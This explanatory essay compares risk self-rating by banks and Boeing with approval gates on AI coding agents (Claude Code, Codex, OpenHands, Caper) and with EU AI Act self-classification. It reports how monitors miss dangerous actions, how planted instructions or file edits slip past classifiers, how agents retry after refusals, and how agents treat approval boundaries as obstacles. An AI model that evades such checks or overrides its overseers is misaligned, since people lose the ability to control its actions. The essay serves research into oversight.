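A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders generally prefer the bank to hold less capital per loan, because it can then lend more with the same capital. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

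Under Basel I, the international standard of 1988, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed weight. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to derive the weights from their own models. For each loan, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. A formula turns these estimates into a weight. Banks could instead choose a more traditional approach that does not use their own estimates.

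Under the formula, a bank that estimates a lower chance of default needs less capital. For a €100 million company loan with two and a half years left to run and a 45 percent loss if the borrower defaults, an estimated 2 percent chance of default gives a weight of about 115 percent. At the basic 8 percent minimum, the bank then needs €9.2 million of capital. An estimate of 1 percent lowers the weight to about 92 percent and the capital to €7.4 million, a fifth less.

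The estimate works much like a hazard class, since the rater's own judgement sets the burden on the rater. A default probability measures how likely a bad event is, whereas a hazard class measures how bad it would be, but a single low estimate is about as hard to expose as a low hazard class. Borrowers with a true 1 percent chance of default sometimes default, so one default doesn't show that an estimate was too low. It takes a large number of loans to show that the estimates were too low.

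### Estimated and actual defaults in Germany

*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual loans from Germany. Banks there switched from the traditional rules to their own models in stages, which allows a comparison of loans under the two approaches.

In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues reported that the default rates banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. With an error of that size, a bank that expected 100 defaults among 10,000 loans would have 150 to 200. Loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, although they carried lower risk weights.

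The gap of 0.5 to 1 point is weak evidence of bias by itself, because German banks adopted the models just before the financial crisis. An honest estimate made in 2007 would have looked too low a few years later. Banks are also supposed to estimate an average over good and bad years, so actual defaults should exceed the estimates in a recession. But the crisis also hit borrowers whose loans were under the traditional rules, so it doesn't easily explain why the loans with lower risk weights did worse.

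Behn and colleagues found that underreporting was more pronounced at the banks that gained more from it, a pattern that is harder to explain innocently. Building models on data from calm years would have made every bank too optimistic, but there would be no obvious reason for the error to grow with the gain. Large banks may have had different customers from small ones, which could explain a difference in default rates but not why a bank's estimates fell short of its own customers' defaults.

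An early version of the study, also titled *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, even though they reported less risk to the regulator. If the banks had believed their own estimates, they would have had less reason to charge more. But interest rates also depend on competition and on how much a borrower needs the money, and the employees who set prices may not have been the ones who built the models. So the banks probably had information that the regulatory estimates left out, but it isn't clear that any particular person removed it.

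In a summary for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence about the models. Fixed weights leave a bank no estimate to understate, but they require the same capital for a sound borrower as for a shaky one in the same category, and the bank can charge the shaky one more.

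### Different banks rating the same loan

Actual defaults depend partly on luck and the economy, so they are an imperfect check on banks' risk estimates. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing banks with each other. It uses syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Each bank estimates the same borrower's chance of default, so differences between the estimates come from the banks, not the borrower.

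Banks' risk estimates for the same loan normally differ somewhat because they use different models, but honest differences should have little to do with how much capital each bank has. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The effect was larger for big, risky and opaque loans. A low estimate saves more capital on a big loan, and it would be harder for an outsider to dispute on an opaque one.

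In their working paper, Plosser and Santos estimate that the difference in default probability across a whole portfolio can be as much as one percentage point, enough to raise the typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 ratio by as much as 33 percent. That ratio is a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A 33 percent increase would make a bank at 9 percent appear to be at 12 percent without raising any money, because its risk-weighted assets would shrink by a quarter. These are the largest differences, and typical ones are smaller.

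Plosser and Santos accounted for the possibility that a bank might have an optimistic culture and also happen to hold little capital. They included bank fixed effects, a statistical method that removes whatever is constant about each bank, and still found that a bank's estimates tended to be lower when its own capital was lower. The arithmetic of the capital ratio can't explain this finding either, because low estimates raise a bank's reported ratio, which would make them go with high capital rather than low capital.

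They also found that low-capital banks' estimates did less to explain the interest rates on the loans. Another possible explanation is that banks short of capital also spend less on credit analysis. This would make their estimates less accurate, but it is not clear why it would make them lower.

The syndicate study has no independent measure of the truth, so the high-capital banks could in principle have been too cautious. The German study uses defaults as such a measure, but the crisis complicates its results. Despite their different weaknesses, both studies found lower estimates where a bank had more to gain from them. Neither gives the share of loans that banks rated too low, because an average shortfall can come from a few estimates that were far too low or from slightly low estimates on most loans.

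### The 787's batteries

Aviation has no comparable set of ratings, only cases that investigators examined after something went wrong. In one, Boeing's safety assessment of the 787's lithium-ion batteries left out the most severe effects of a fire, and the FAA did not notice.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. The investigators' report, the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), identifies a mistaken assumption in Boeing's safety assessment. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), Boeing had assumed that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells would make only that cell vent, without a fire. Boeing gave no engineering justification for this and did not consider what would happen if it was wrong. In Boston, heat spread from cell to cell.

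The assumption affected the design, because engineers who expect only one cell to vent have no reason to build a battery that can contain a fire in all eight. The NTSB cited the missing design requirements in its finding of probable cause.

Boeing's estimate of how often the battery would fail was almost certainly wrong too, but it took failures in service to show it. Boeing had predicted one failure in 10 million flight hours, according to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*, and two occurred within the first 100,000 hours. At the predicted rate, 0.01 failures would be expected in that time, and the chance of two or more was about one in 20,000. The NTSB's findings concern missing analysis and include no evidence that anyone at Boeing knew the assumption was false.

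### A bearing on the MD-11

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter and its pylon, which holds the engine to the wing, tore away during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The airplane crashed just beyond the airport, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The investigation was still open on the first anniversary of the crash, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*, and there is no official cause yet. At the end of a hearing in May 2026, the NTSB (2026) hoped to finish its report by May 2027.

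The evidence so far points to a bearing at the back of the pylon. The bearing sits inside two side-by-side metal lugs, and a bolt through it connects them to the wing. Its outer ring, or race, had a groove on the inside. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* from January 2026 describes fatigue cracks that began all around the groove and made up about three-quarters of the fracture surface.

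Boeing had known for years that this race could break. It took over the MD-11 when it bought the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. The table is based on the hearing evidence reported in Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026).

| Date | What Boeing learned or told airlines | How it treated the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An airline reported a broken race and a bent lug | Advised replacing the parts; investigators found no sign of a formal safety review |
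| September 2007 | Mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug | Its safety review board decided this was "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | A letter told airlines about the 2007 race failure but not the cracked lug | Called existing inspections sufficient; recommended a new bearing without the groove |
| By early 2009 | Three more reports of bearing trouble, one with deformed lugs | Filed one of them as an extension of the 2007 case |
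| February 2011 | A second letter described four broken races but no lug damage | Concluded that the failure would not result in a "safety of flight condition" |

Boeing reasoned in 2007 that a broken bearing race would not make the lugs fail, and that if one lug failed the other would hold. On the UPS flight both lugs broke. Boeing seems to have rated the bearing without giving enough weight to how its failure affected the parts around it, although by early 2009 it had three reports of lug damage. Its MCAS tests similarly left out the other effects of a false sensor reading.

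During the MD-11's development, a supplier classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, which are parts whose failure could be catastrophic. Teresa Konopka, a former Boeing safety engineer, writes in AVweb's *Guest Post* that the lugs themselves were in the lower class. The supplier's version seems more likely, because a later Boeing application listed the lugs among the MD-11's principal structural elements.

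McDonnell Douglas had earlier given the same kind of failure a higher rating. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company called failures of this race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. The MD-11 did not exist then, so the bulletin must have concerned an earlier airplane, and engineers could have had reasons to rate the MD-11's bearing differently. Guzzetti was still surprised that Boeing had not used the same words in 2011.

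Airlines relied on Boeing's lower rating. UPS reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to act. Its maintenance program never required Boeing's detailed bearing inspection, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026). UPS blames Boeing for calling the issue no threat to flight safety and for leaving the new inspection out of the approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory. Guzzetti thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all share responsibility. Boeing had, after all, redesigned the bearing and told airlines what a broken one looked like. After the crash, UPS checked its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three.

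The rating also stayed the same despite new evidence. In 2014, according to Aviation Week, Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait 29,260 flights instead of 19,900 before the first advanced inspection of parts that included the lugs. Boeing supported the request with a fatigue calculation from the original certification, and the FAA agreed. Konopka lists five bearing failures before the request, all between 6,058 and 13,650 flights. Investigators found ten failures from before the crash, of which airlines had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, with only two reported to both.

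At the hearing, an FAA adviser said people had misunderstood how severe the bearing's failure could be, and that the determination might have been different if the 2007 lug crack had come up in the reporting process. A Boeing director could not explain how his predecessors had decided which failures to report, but said all of them would be reportable today. No public evidence so far indicates that anyone at Boeing chose the low rating knowing it was wrong. But Boeing no longer has the analysis it did after the 2002 failure, so investigators may never learn how it reached that first judgement.

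### Who would have paid for a higher rating

Banks and Boeing both stood to lose by rating a risk higher. A bank's cost is direct and easy to calculate, because each loan with a higher risk estimate needs more capital. On the 787, a more severe assessment would have required a stronger battery design while Boeing was still developing the airplane. On the MD-11, much of the cost would have fallen on airlines, because mechanics have to remove an engine to inspect the bearing properly. Boeing itself would have faced more engineering work, FAA scrutiny and unhappy customers, which gave it a weaker incentive than a bank has to rate the risk low.

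The banking studies are also the only ones here that can show a tendency to rate risk too low, because they cover ordinary loans as well as failed ones. They link low ratings to incentives but don't test that link directly, because they did not change who does the rating, as experimenters have done with auditors. A similar study would be possible in aviation. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under its safety reporting agreement, and about half are classed as potential safety issues. If engineers with no stake in the outcome rated a random sample of the other half again, the FAA would learn how often such reports are rated too low.

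The evidence that raters knew they were understating risk is also strongest in banking, where underreporting was greater when banks gained more from it, and interest rates hint that banks privately knew the risk was higher. There is no such evidence for the 787, the MD-11 or the hazard class of MCAS, and honest mistakes could explain all three.

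## Who decides how much checking an AI output gets?

A tiered gate has far less time for each rating than an engineer or a bank. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task by issuing its own commands, may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and each one needs a rating before it takes effect. In 2026, that rating comes from the agent itself, a separate model, a fixed rule, or a form that staff fill in, and many products combine these. The ratings apply to single actions or projects, unlike the risk categories that laws and AI laboratories apply to a whole model.

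A sorter can miss a dangerous action by passing it as low-risk, or raise a false alarm by stopping a safe one. A stricter sorter usually misses less but raises more false alarms. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted text meant to hijack them. One method missed 5 percent of the risky cases but flagged 90 percent of the safe ones. The paper's own method had the lowest rates of both errors, but it still missed 4 percent of the risky cases and flagged 37 percent of the safe ones. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, so newer models may do better.

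### The agent labels its own action

OpenHands is an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, which write, run and test software. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) lists built-in security analysis among the features that set the toolkit apart from rival kits. According to OpenHands' *Security*, the toolkit adds a required risk field to every tool that can change something, and the agent fills in the field as it writes the command. Low is for actions that only read, medium for editing files or calling outside services, and high for deleting files, running system commands or gaining extra privileges. Under the default confirmation policy, the user has to approve actions labeled high or unknown, while actions the agent labels low or medium run at once.

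The agent has more context than most outside reviewers because it has the whole conversation, and its label requires no extra model call. But the label depends on the same beliefs that led the agent to choose the action. An agent that mistakes a shared database for its own test copy will probably rate the hazard of changing it too low.

OpenHands' documentation is inconsistent about whether the agent writes its own label. The first guide describes a label that the agent writes itself, as does *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. A second guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, describes the analyzer as using a separate model to avoid conflicts with the main agent. A developer who read only the second guide might think the label is more independent than it is.

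An agent's training rewards finishing the task, even though the agent has no budget or launch date to protect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on OpenAI's coding agent as pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The user also gains from a low-risk label in the short run, because the work continues uninterrupted.

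OpenHands' guides give no error rates for the label, and the nearest research measures slightly different things. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents systematically overestimate their own chance of success. Their estimates tended to be best when they were told to look for bugs in the finished work, but some overconfidence remained. These estimates concern success rather than safety, but an agent that overrates its work may also overlook the harm in it.

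Models seem to judge risk better when they have no task of their own to finish. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compared how OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators labelled tools' security attributes from the same written descriptions. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In one disagreement, the model rated a web-browsing tool as low in sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate because it could help with phishing. A model may also recognise a risk and go ahead anyway, the problem named in the title of *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025).

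A detector can be highly accurate and still miss many insecure actions when those actions are rare. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (2025) reports 98.6 percent accuracy for a separate prompt that looks for insecure actions by coding agents. If two actions in a hundred were insecure, a detector that called everything safe would be 98 percent accurate.

OpenHands warns that a model that rates its own actions can be manipulated, and lets developers add analyzers based on fixed rules. When the analyzers disagree, the highest rating applies, so the agent's label can raise the final rating but not lower it.

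### A separate model decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files, and they accepted 93 percent of the requests. In its automatic mode, a separate model called a classifier allows or blocks each action in the user's place. Anthropic made this mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the starting mode on every plan.

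According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also strips out the results that tools return, because they could contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

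The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged, so it can clear those actions but can't flag new ones. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

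OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a second agent decides on its requests to do anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything. OpenAI gives its reviewer the tool results that Anthropic withholds, which supplies more evidence but also exposes the reviewer to any instructions planted in them.

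*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Anthropic's gate on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The gate did far worse than in Anthropic's own results. The table compares these findings with the two companies' own figures.

| Gate and test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes (Anthropic) | 17% | – |
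| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code: 10,000 ordinary actions by staff (Anthropic) | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: 253 actions on ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% | – |
| Claude Code: the 160 of those that reached the classifier (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex: synthetic cases of exceeding instructions (OpenAI) | 9.7% | – |
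| Codex: synthetic attacks through planted text (OpenAI) | 0.7% | – |
| Codex: real requests to leave the sandbox (OpenAI) | – | At most 0.9% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure. Both figures can be right, since Anthropic's real cases came from its own employees' sessions, while Ji and colleagues used 128 prompts designed to be ambiguous. Neither set shows how often the gate fails for an ordinary user. A gate's score also depends on how danger is defined. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) scores gates against 125 actions labelled by one of its authors, and 54 of those actions are ambiguous cases that another person might well label differently.

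The Codex figures need similar care. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests, so at most about 0.9 percent were false alarms. The approval rate doesn't measure how many of those requests the reviewer should have refused. The 0.7 percent miss rate for planted text covers three serious kinds of attack. Across all the kinds tested, including deletion and tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8 percent, although Trębacz and colleagues regard most of the extra misses as too minor to block.

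Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned, which compared the two gates. None of 720 attacks through planted text succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in automatic mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the agents, since with no gate 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03 percent against Sol. On those numbers, Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

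#### Compared with the user

Anthropic justifies its gate partly by how badly people do the same job. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

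The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they were probably less careful than a developer protecting a live system. But Anthropic reports that users in general approve 97 percent of requests and reject 39 percent of the longer plans that Claude presents for approval. They evidently check more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* builds the same effect into a simulation, in which a reviewer who receives more requests catches a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

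In a tiered gate, the human check gets worse as the sorter sends more actions to it, so a cautious sorter can weaken the full check.

Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

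The classifier gains nothing from finishing the task, but its developer benefits if it rarely interrupts. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, those who use automatic mode produce about 25 percent more code changes. Developers also have a safety reason to avoid false alarms. OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate for its automatic code reviewer because users bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms. This reasoning is sound, but it also lets a company justify setting the threshold where its customers prefer it.

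### A fixed rule decides

A fixed rule decides which of Codex's actions go to the reviewer, and most never do. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access and the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. Actions inside that boundary run without review. In one internal sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the boundary and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven.

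Such a rule uses little evidence, such as which folder a file is in, which tool the agent requests, or which address it is trying to reach. OpenAI's internal policy, excerpted in *Running Codex safely*, allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The great advantage over having a model decide is that an agent can't change the outcome by arguing. The weakness is that location is only a proxy for harm.

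Claude Code's rules exempt reading, searching and any edit to a file inside the project from the classifier's check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review and undo project edits through version control. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something fell under this exemption. The gate missed 92.9 percent of the dangerous actions on clean-up tasks, where agents often edited a file to do what they could have done with a command, which the classifier would have checked. This resembles the certification of the MAX, where the angle-of-attack sensors were not reviewed because they were unchanged, although a new function depended on them.

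Different developers set different rules for the same action. OpenHands gives file deletion as an example of high risk, while one of Claude Code's optional modes automatically approves deletion inside the working folder. Both rules are defensible because neither distinguishes harmless deletions, such as removing a temporary file, from harmful ones, such as removing the only copy of a program.

Users often write the exemptions themselves, so the person who benefits from a low tier assigns it. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some commands run without approval. For 5 percent the rule covered every command, and for another 43 percent it was almost as broad. Claude Code suspends such rules in automatic mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's settings file can't turn that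 mode on, so someone who shares a project can't choose the approval check for the people who open it.

Most published error rates for rules are high. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* reports that Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may call, missed 47 percent of the risky cases and flagged 37 percent of the safe ones. Even a perfectly enforced rule can get results like these if it draws the boundary in the wrong place.

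#### Judging the effect instead of the text

Models and rules that judge only the text of a command can miss what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code as well. A sorter that gets only the command has to treat both cases the same.

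Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy with no network and records what it changed, what it read and what it tried to contact. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a twin whose tool is safe. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and interfered with 1 percent of the safe twins. The same model without the report blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. The model did no better on the twins when it had to predict the effects instead of observing them.

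| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These figures probably overstate Caper's advantage, because its developers built this benchmark around hidden effects, which Caper detects. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7 percent of tasks under Caper, 14.8 percent under Claude Code's automatic mode and 19.7 percent with no gate. Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the result reflects the design more than the product Anthropic sells. The observed effects helped only when the judge was a capable model. With a weaker model, reporting them cut false alarms from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose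 from 25.5 to 33.3 percent.

A single trial run also shows only what the command did that time. A tool that responds to the date or its surroundings may behave differently later. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to Caper.

### Staff answer a questionnaire

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, plans to have AI assess the risks of its product changes, the US public radio network NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists requirements. The team then confirms that it has met them before launch. Internal documents indicated that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

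The system relies on what the team writes about its own project. Projects in the low tier skip the discussion with human reviewers, who could previously delay a launch. The team therefore benefits from a low rating because it can launch sooner. No error rates are public in either direction, so nobody outside Meta can tell how many risky projects pass the questionnaire.

Meta told NPR that it automated only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for new and complex ones, and audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former director of responsible innovation there said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

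This arrangement is the closest of the four to Boeing's. The FAA relied on Boeing's description when it decided how closely to examine MCAS, and a team at Meta can likewise describe a new function as a small extension of an old one without writing anything false. The automated system handles a thousand descriptions more consistently than people would, but that doesn't help if the questionnaire has no question about the dangerous part.

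### When the full check is a proof

The strictest full check available is a machine-checked proof. Someone uses a formal language to state a property of a program, for example that it never pays more than the amount on an invoice, and supplies a proof. A small checking program, such as the core of the proof system Lean, then verifies every step. A language model can write both the program and the proof, and nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

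In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI safety on this idea. Their design has a world model, which is a mathematical model of how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. A verifier that must approve outputs before they take effect acts as a gatekeeper. That year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million research programme on such gatekeepers, led by Dalrymple.

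Products released since then cover much less. In 2025 Amazon Web Services released Automated Reasoning checks, which turn an organisation's written policy into logical rules and test a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon claims up to 99 percent accuracy. The logic is exact, but a language model first has to translate the answer into logical form, and no guarantee covers errors in that translation.

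The gates on coding agents described above don't require a proof. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewers such as theirs to provide deterministic guarantees. The Codex sandbox comes closer, because the operating system enforces one simple rule, that the agent can't write outside certain folders, whatever it tries. Caper doesn't need a world model because it runs the command and observes the result, but the result covers only one run, whereas a proof would cover every run that the world model describes.

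#### What the guarantee leaves out

A proof gate protects only against the outputs that reach it. Suppose that 100 of an agent's outputs are dangerous and a sorter wrongly places 5 of them in the low tier. A perfect checker would stop the other 95, but the 5 would take effect unchecked. Improving the checker cannot reduce that number, while a sorter that misplaced only 1 of the 100 would cut it by four-fifths.

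The guarantee also covers only the stated properties. A payment program could be proven never to pay more than the invoice amount and still send the money to the wrong account. The checker would be correct to accept it, because the specification did not cover the account. A weak specification therefore works like a low tier, because the missing property goes unchecked. The output still carries a certificate, which may discourage anyone from looking further.

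The two gaps add to each other. The table tracks the same 100 dangerous outputs through different gates. The last row uses the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Gate | Stopped | Take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker for every output, complete specification | 100 | 0 |
| Perfect checker behind a sorter that misses 5% | 95 | 5 |
| The same, but the specification omits the relevant property for one dangerous output in ten | 85 or 86 | 14 or 15 |
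| The same sorter, with a user's approval in place of the checker | 13 | 87 |

Such gaps occur in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that researchers had proved correct and found 16 bugs. They traced the bugs to false assumptions in the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Sixteen is few for such complicated software, so the proofs were worth having, but a user who took "verified" to mean free of bugs would have been wrong.

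A proof gate inherently has a high rate of false alarms because it blocks every safe output that nobody can prove safe. The stricter and slower the full check is, the more everyone involved gains by having an output skip it, just as a catastrophic rating would have cost Boeing more than a hazardous one.

### How far the comparison with MCAS goes

Gates on AI outputs repeat several features of the MCAS case.

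| | MCAS | Gates on AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What a low rating avoided | A fault tree and a failure modes analysis | The classifier, the user's approval or the proof |
| What the rater examined | The stabilizer's movement, without the false sensor reading behind it | Often the text of a command, without its effects |
| Assumption about people | Pilots would trim promptly and fully | Users read each request before approving it |
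| Change after the rating | Boeing kept the class when it redesigned MCAS | An exemption for a command still applies after the code it runs has changed |
| Who gained from a low rating | Boeing and its customers | Users, product teams, developers, and agents trained to finish tasks |

The comparison fails on the number of decisions, their cost and their reversibility. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction only a handful of times, so no one could have calculated an error rate from its ratings. A gate on a coding agent makes thousands of decisions a day, and its developer can measure how often it is wrong, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. These measurements reveal at least the common kinds of error before anyone dies.

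Rechecking an AI output is also much cheaper than the FAA's second review of the MAX. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the approving model typically took about three seconds per command, and running the whole system cost about two cents per task. At that price, a developer could run the full check on many low-tier outputs, or on a random sample of them, to find out what the sorter misses.

Many AI outputs can also be undone, unlike the two 737 MAX crashes. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, so it matters less if a gate misses a bad edit that someone will notice. Some effects are permanent. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that lets the agent act first, then shows it a summary of its changes and leaves it to reverse them. On the broader benchmark, YoloFS led to slightly more harm than having no gate, 21.2 percent against 19.7 percent, because no one can recall a password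 once an agent has sent it out. Where the summary covered only damaged files, the agent reversed its changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs. The harm remained in 33 of the other 36.

Large numbers also have a disadvantage, because a mistaken rule or a blind spot in a classifier affects every user of the product at once, much as one wrong hazard class affected every MAX. An agent can also try again after a refusal. If a gate missed 17 percent of dangerous attempts and attempts were independent, at least one of three would get through 43 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a gate that catches a dangerous action once will often catch it again, and Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer route after a refusal. Claude Code and Codex both interrupt the agent after three refusals in a row.

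## Who rates the risk of a whole AI system or model?

A gate on a coding agent rates one action at a time, but developers also rate whole products, and those ratings can determine their duties for years. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company judges whether the system it sells is risky enough to need the full set of legal requirements. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, the company judges whether its new model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. In both cases, the company that would have to meet the stricter requirements makes the first judgement, as Boeing did with MCAS.

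### The exemption from the high-risk list

The AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. A system can count as high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. But Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the table follow the law's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

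| What the provider intends the system to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sort incoming documents into categories |
| Improve the result of work that a person has already finished | Polish the language of a drafted letter |
| Detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flag marks that depart from a teacher's usual grading |
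| Prepare for an assessment that someone else will make | Index or translate the documents in a file |

The provision is unclear on whether meeting one condition is enough or whether the provider must separately show that the risk is small. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, takes the stricter reading. The difference matters for software that sorts asylum files by type, for example, because the task is narrow and procedural but a misfiled case could make someone miss a deadline.

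All four conditions depend on what the provider intends. Suppose a company sells software that summarises job applications and describes it as preparation for the recruiter's decision. If recruiters read only the summaries, the software would largely decide who gets an interview, but the description would still be accurate. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim was accurate in the same way.

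The law's exception for profiling is harder to get around because it depends on what the system does, not on the purpose the provider states. A system on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. If the recruitment software also scored the applicants, it would probably lose the exemption.

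A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system and give it to a national authority on request, but nobody has to approve its conclusion before the system goes on sale. The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*, an unofficial copy of the law.

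### When an authority disagrees

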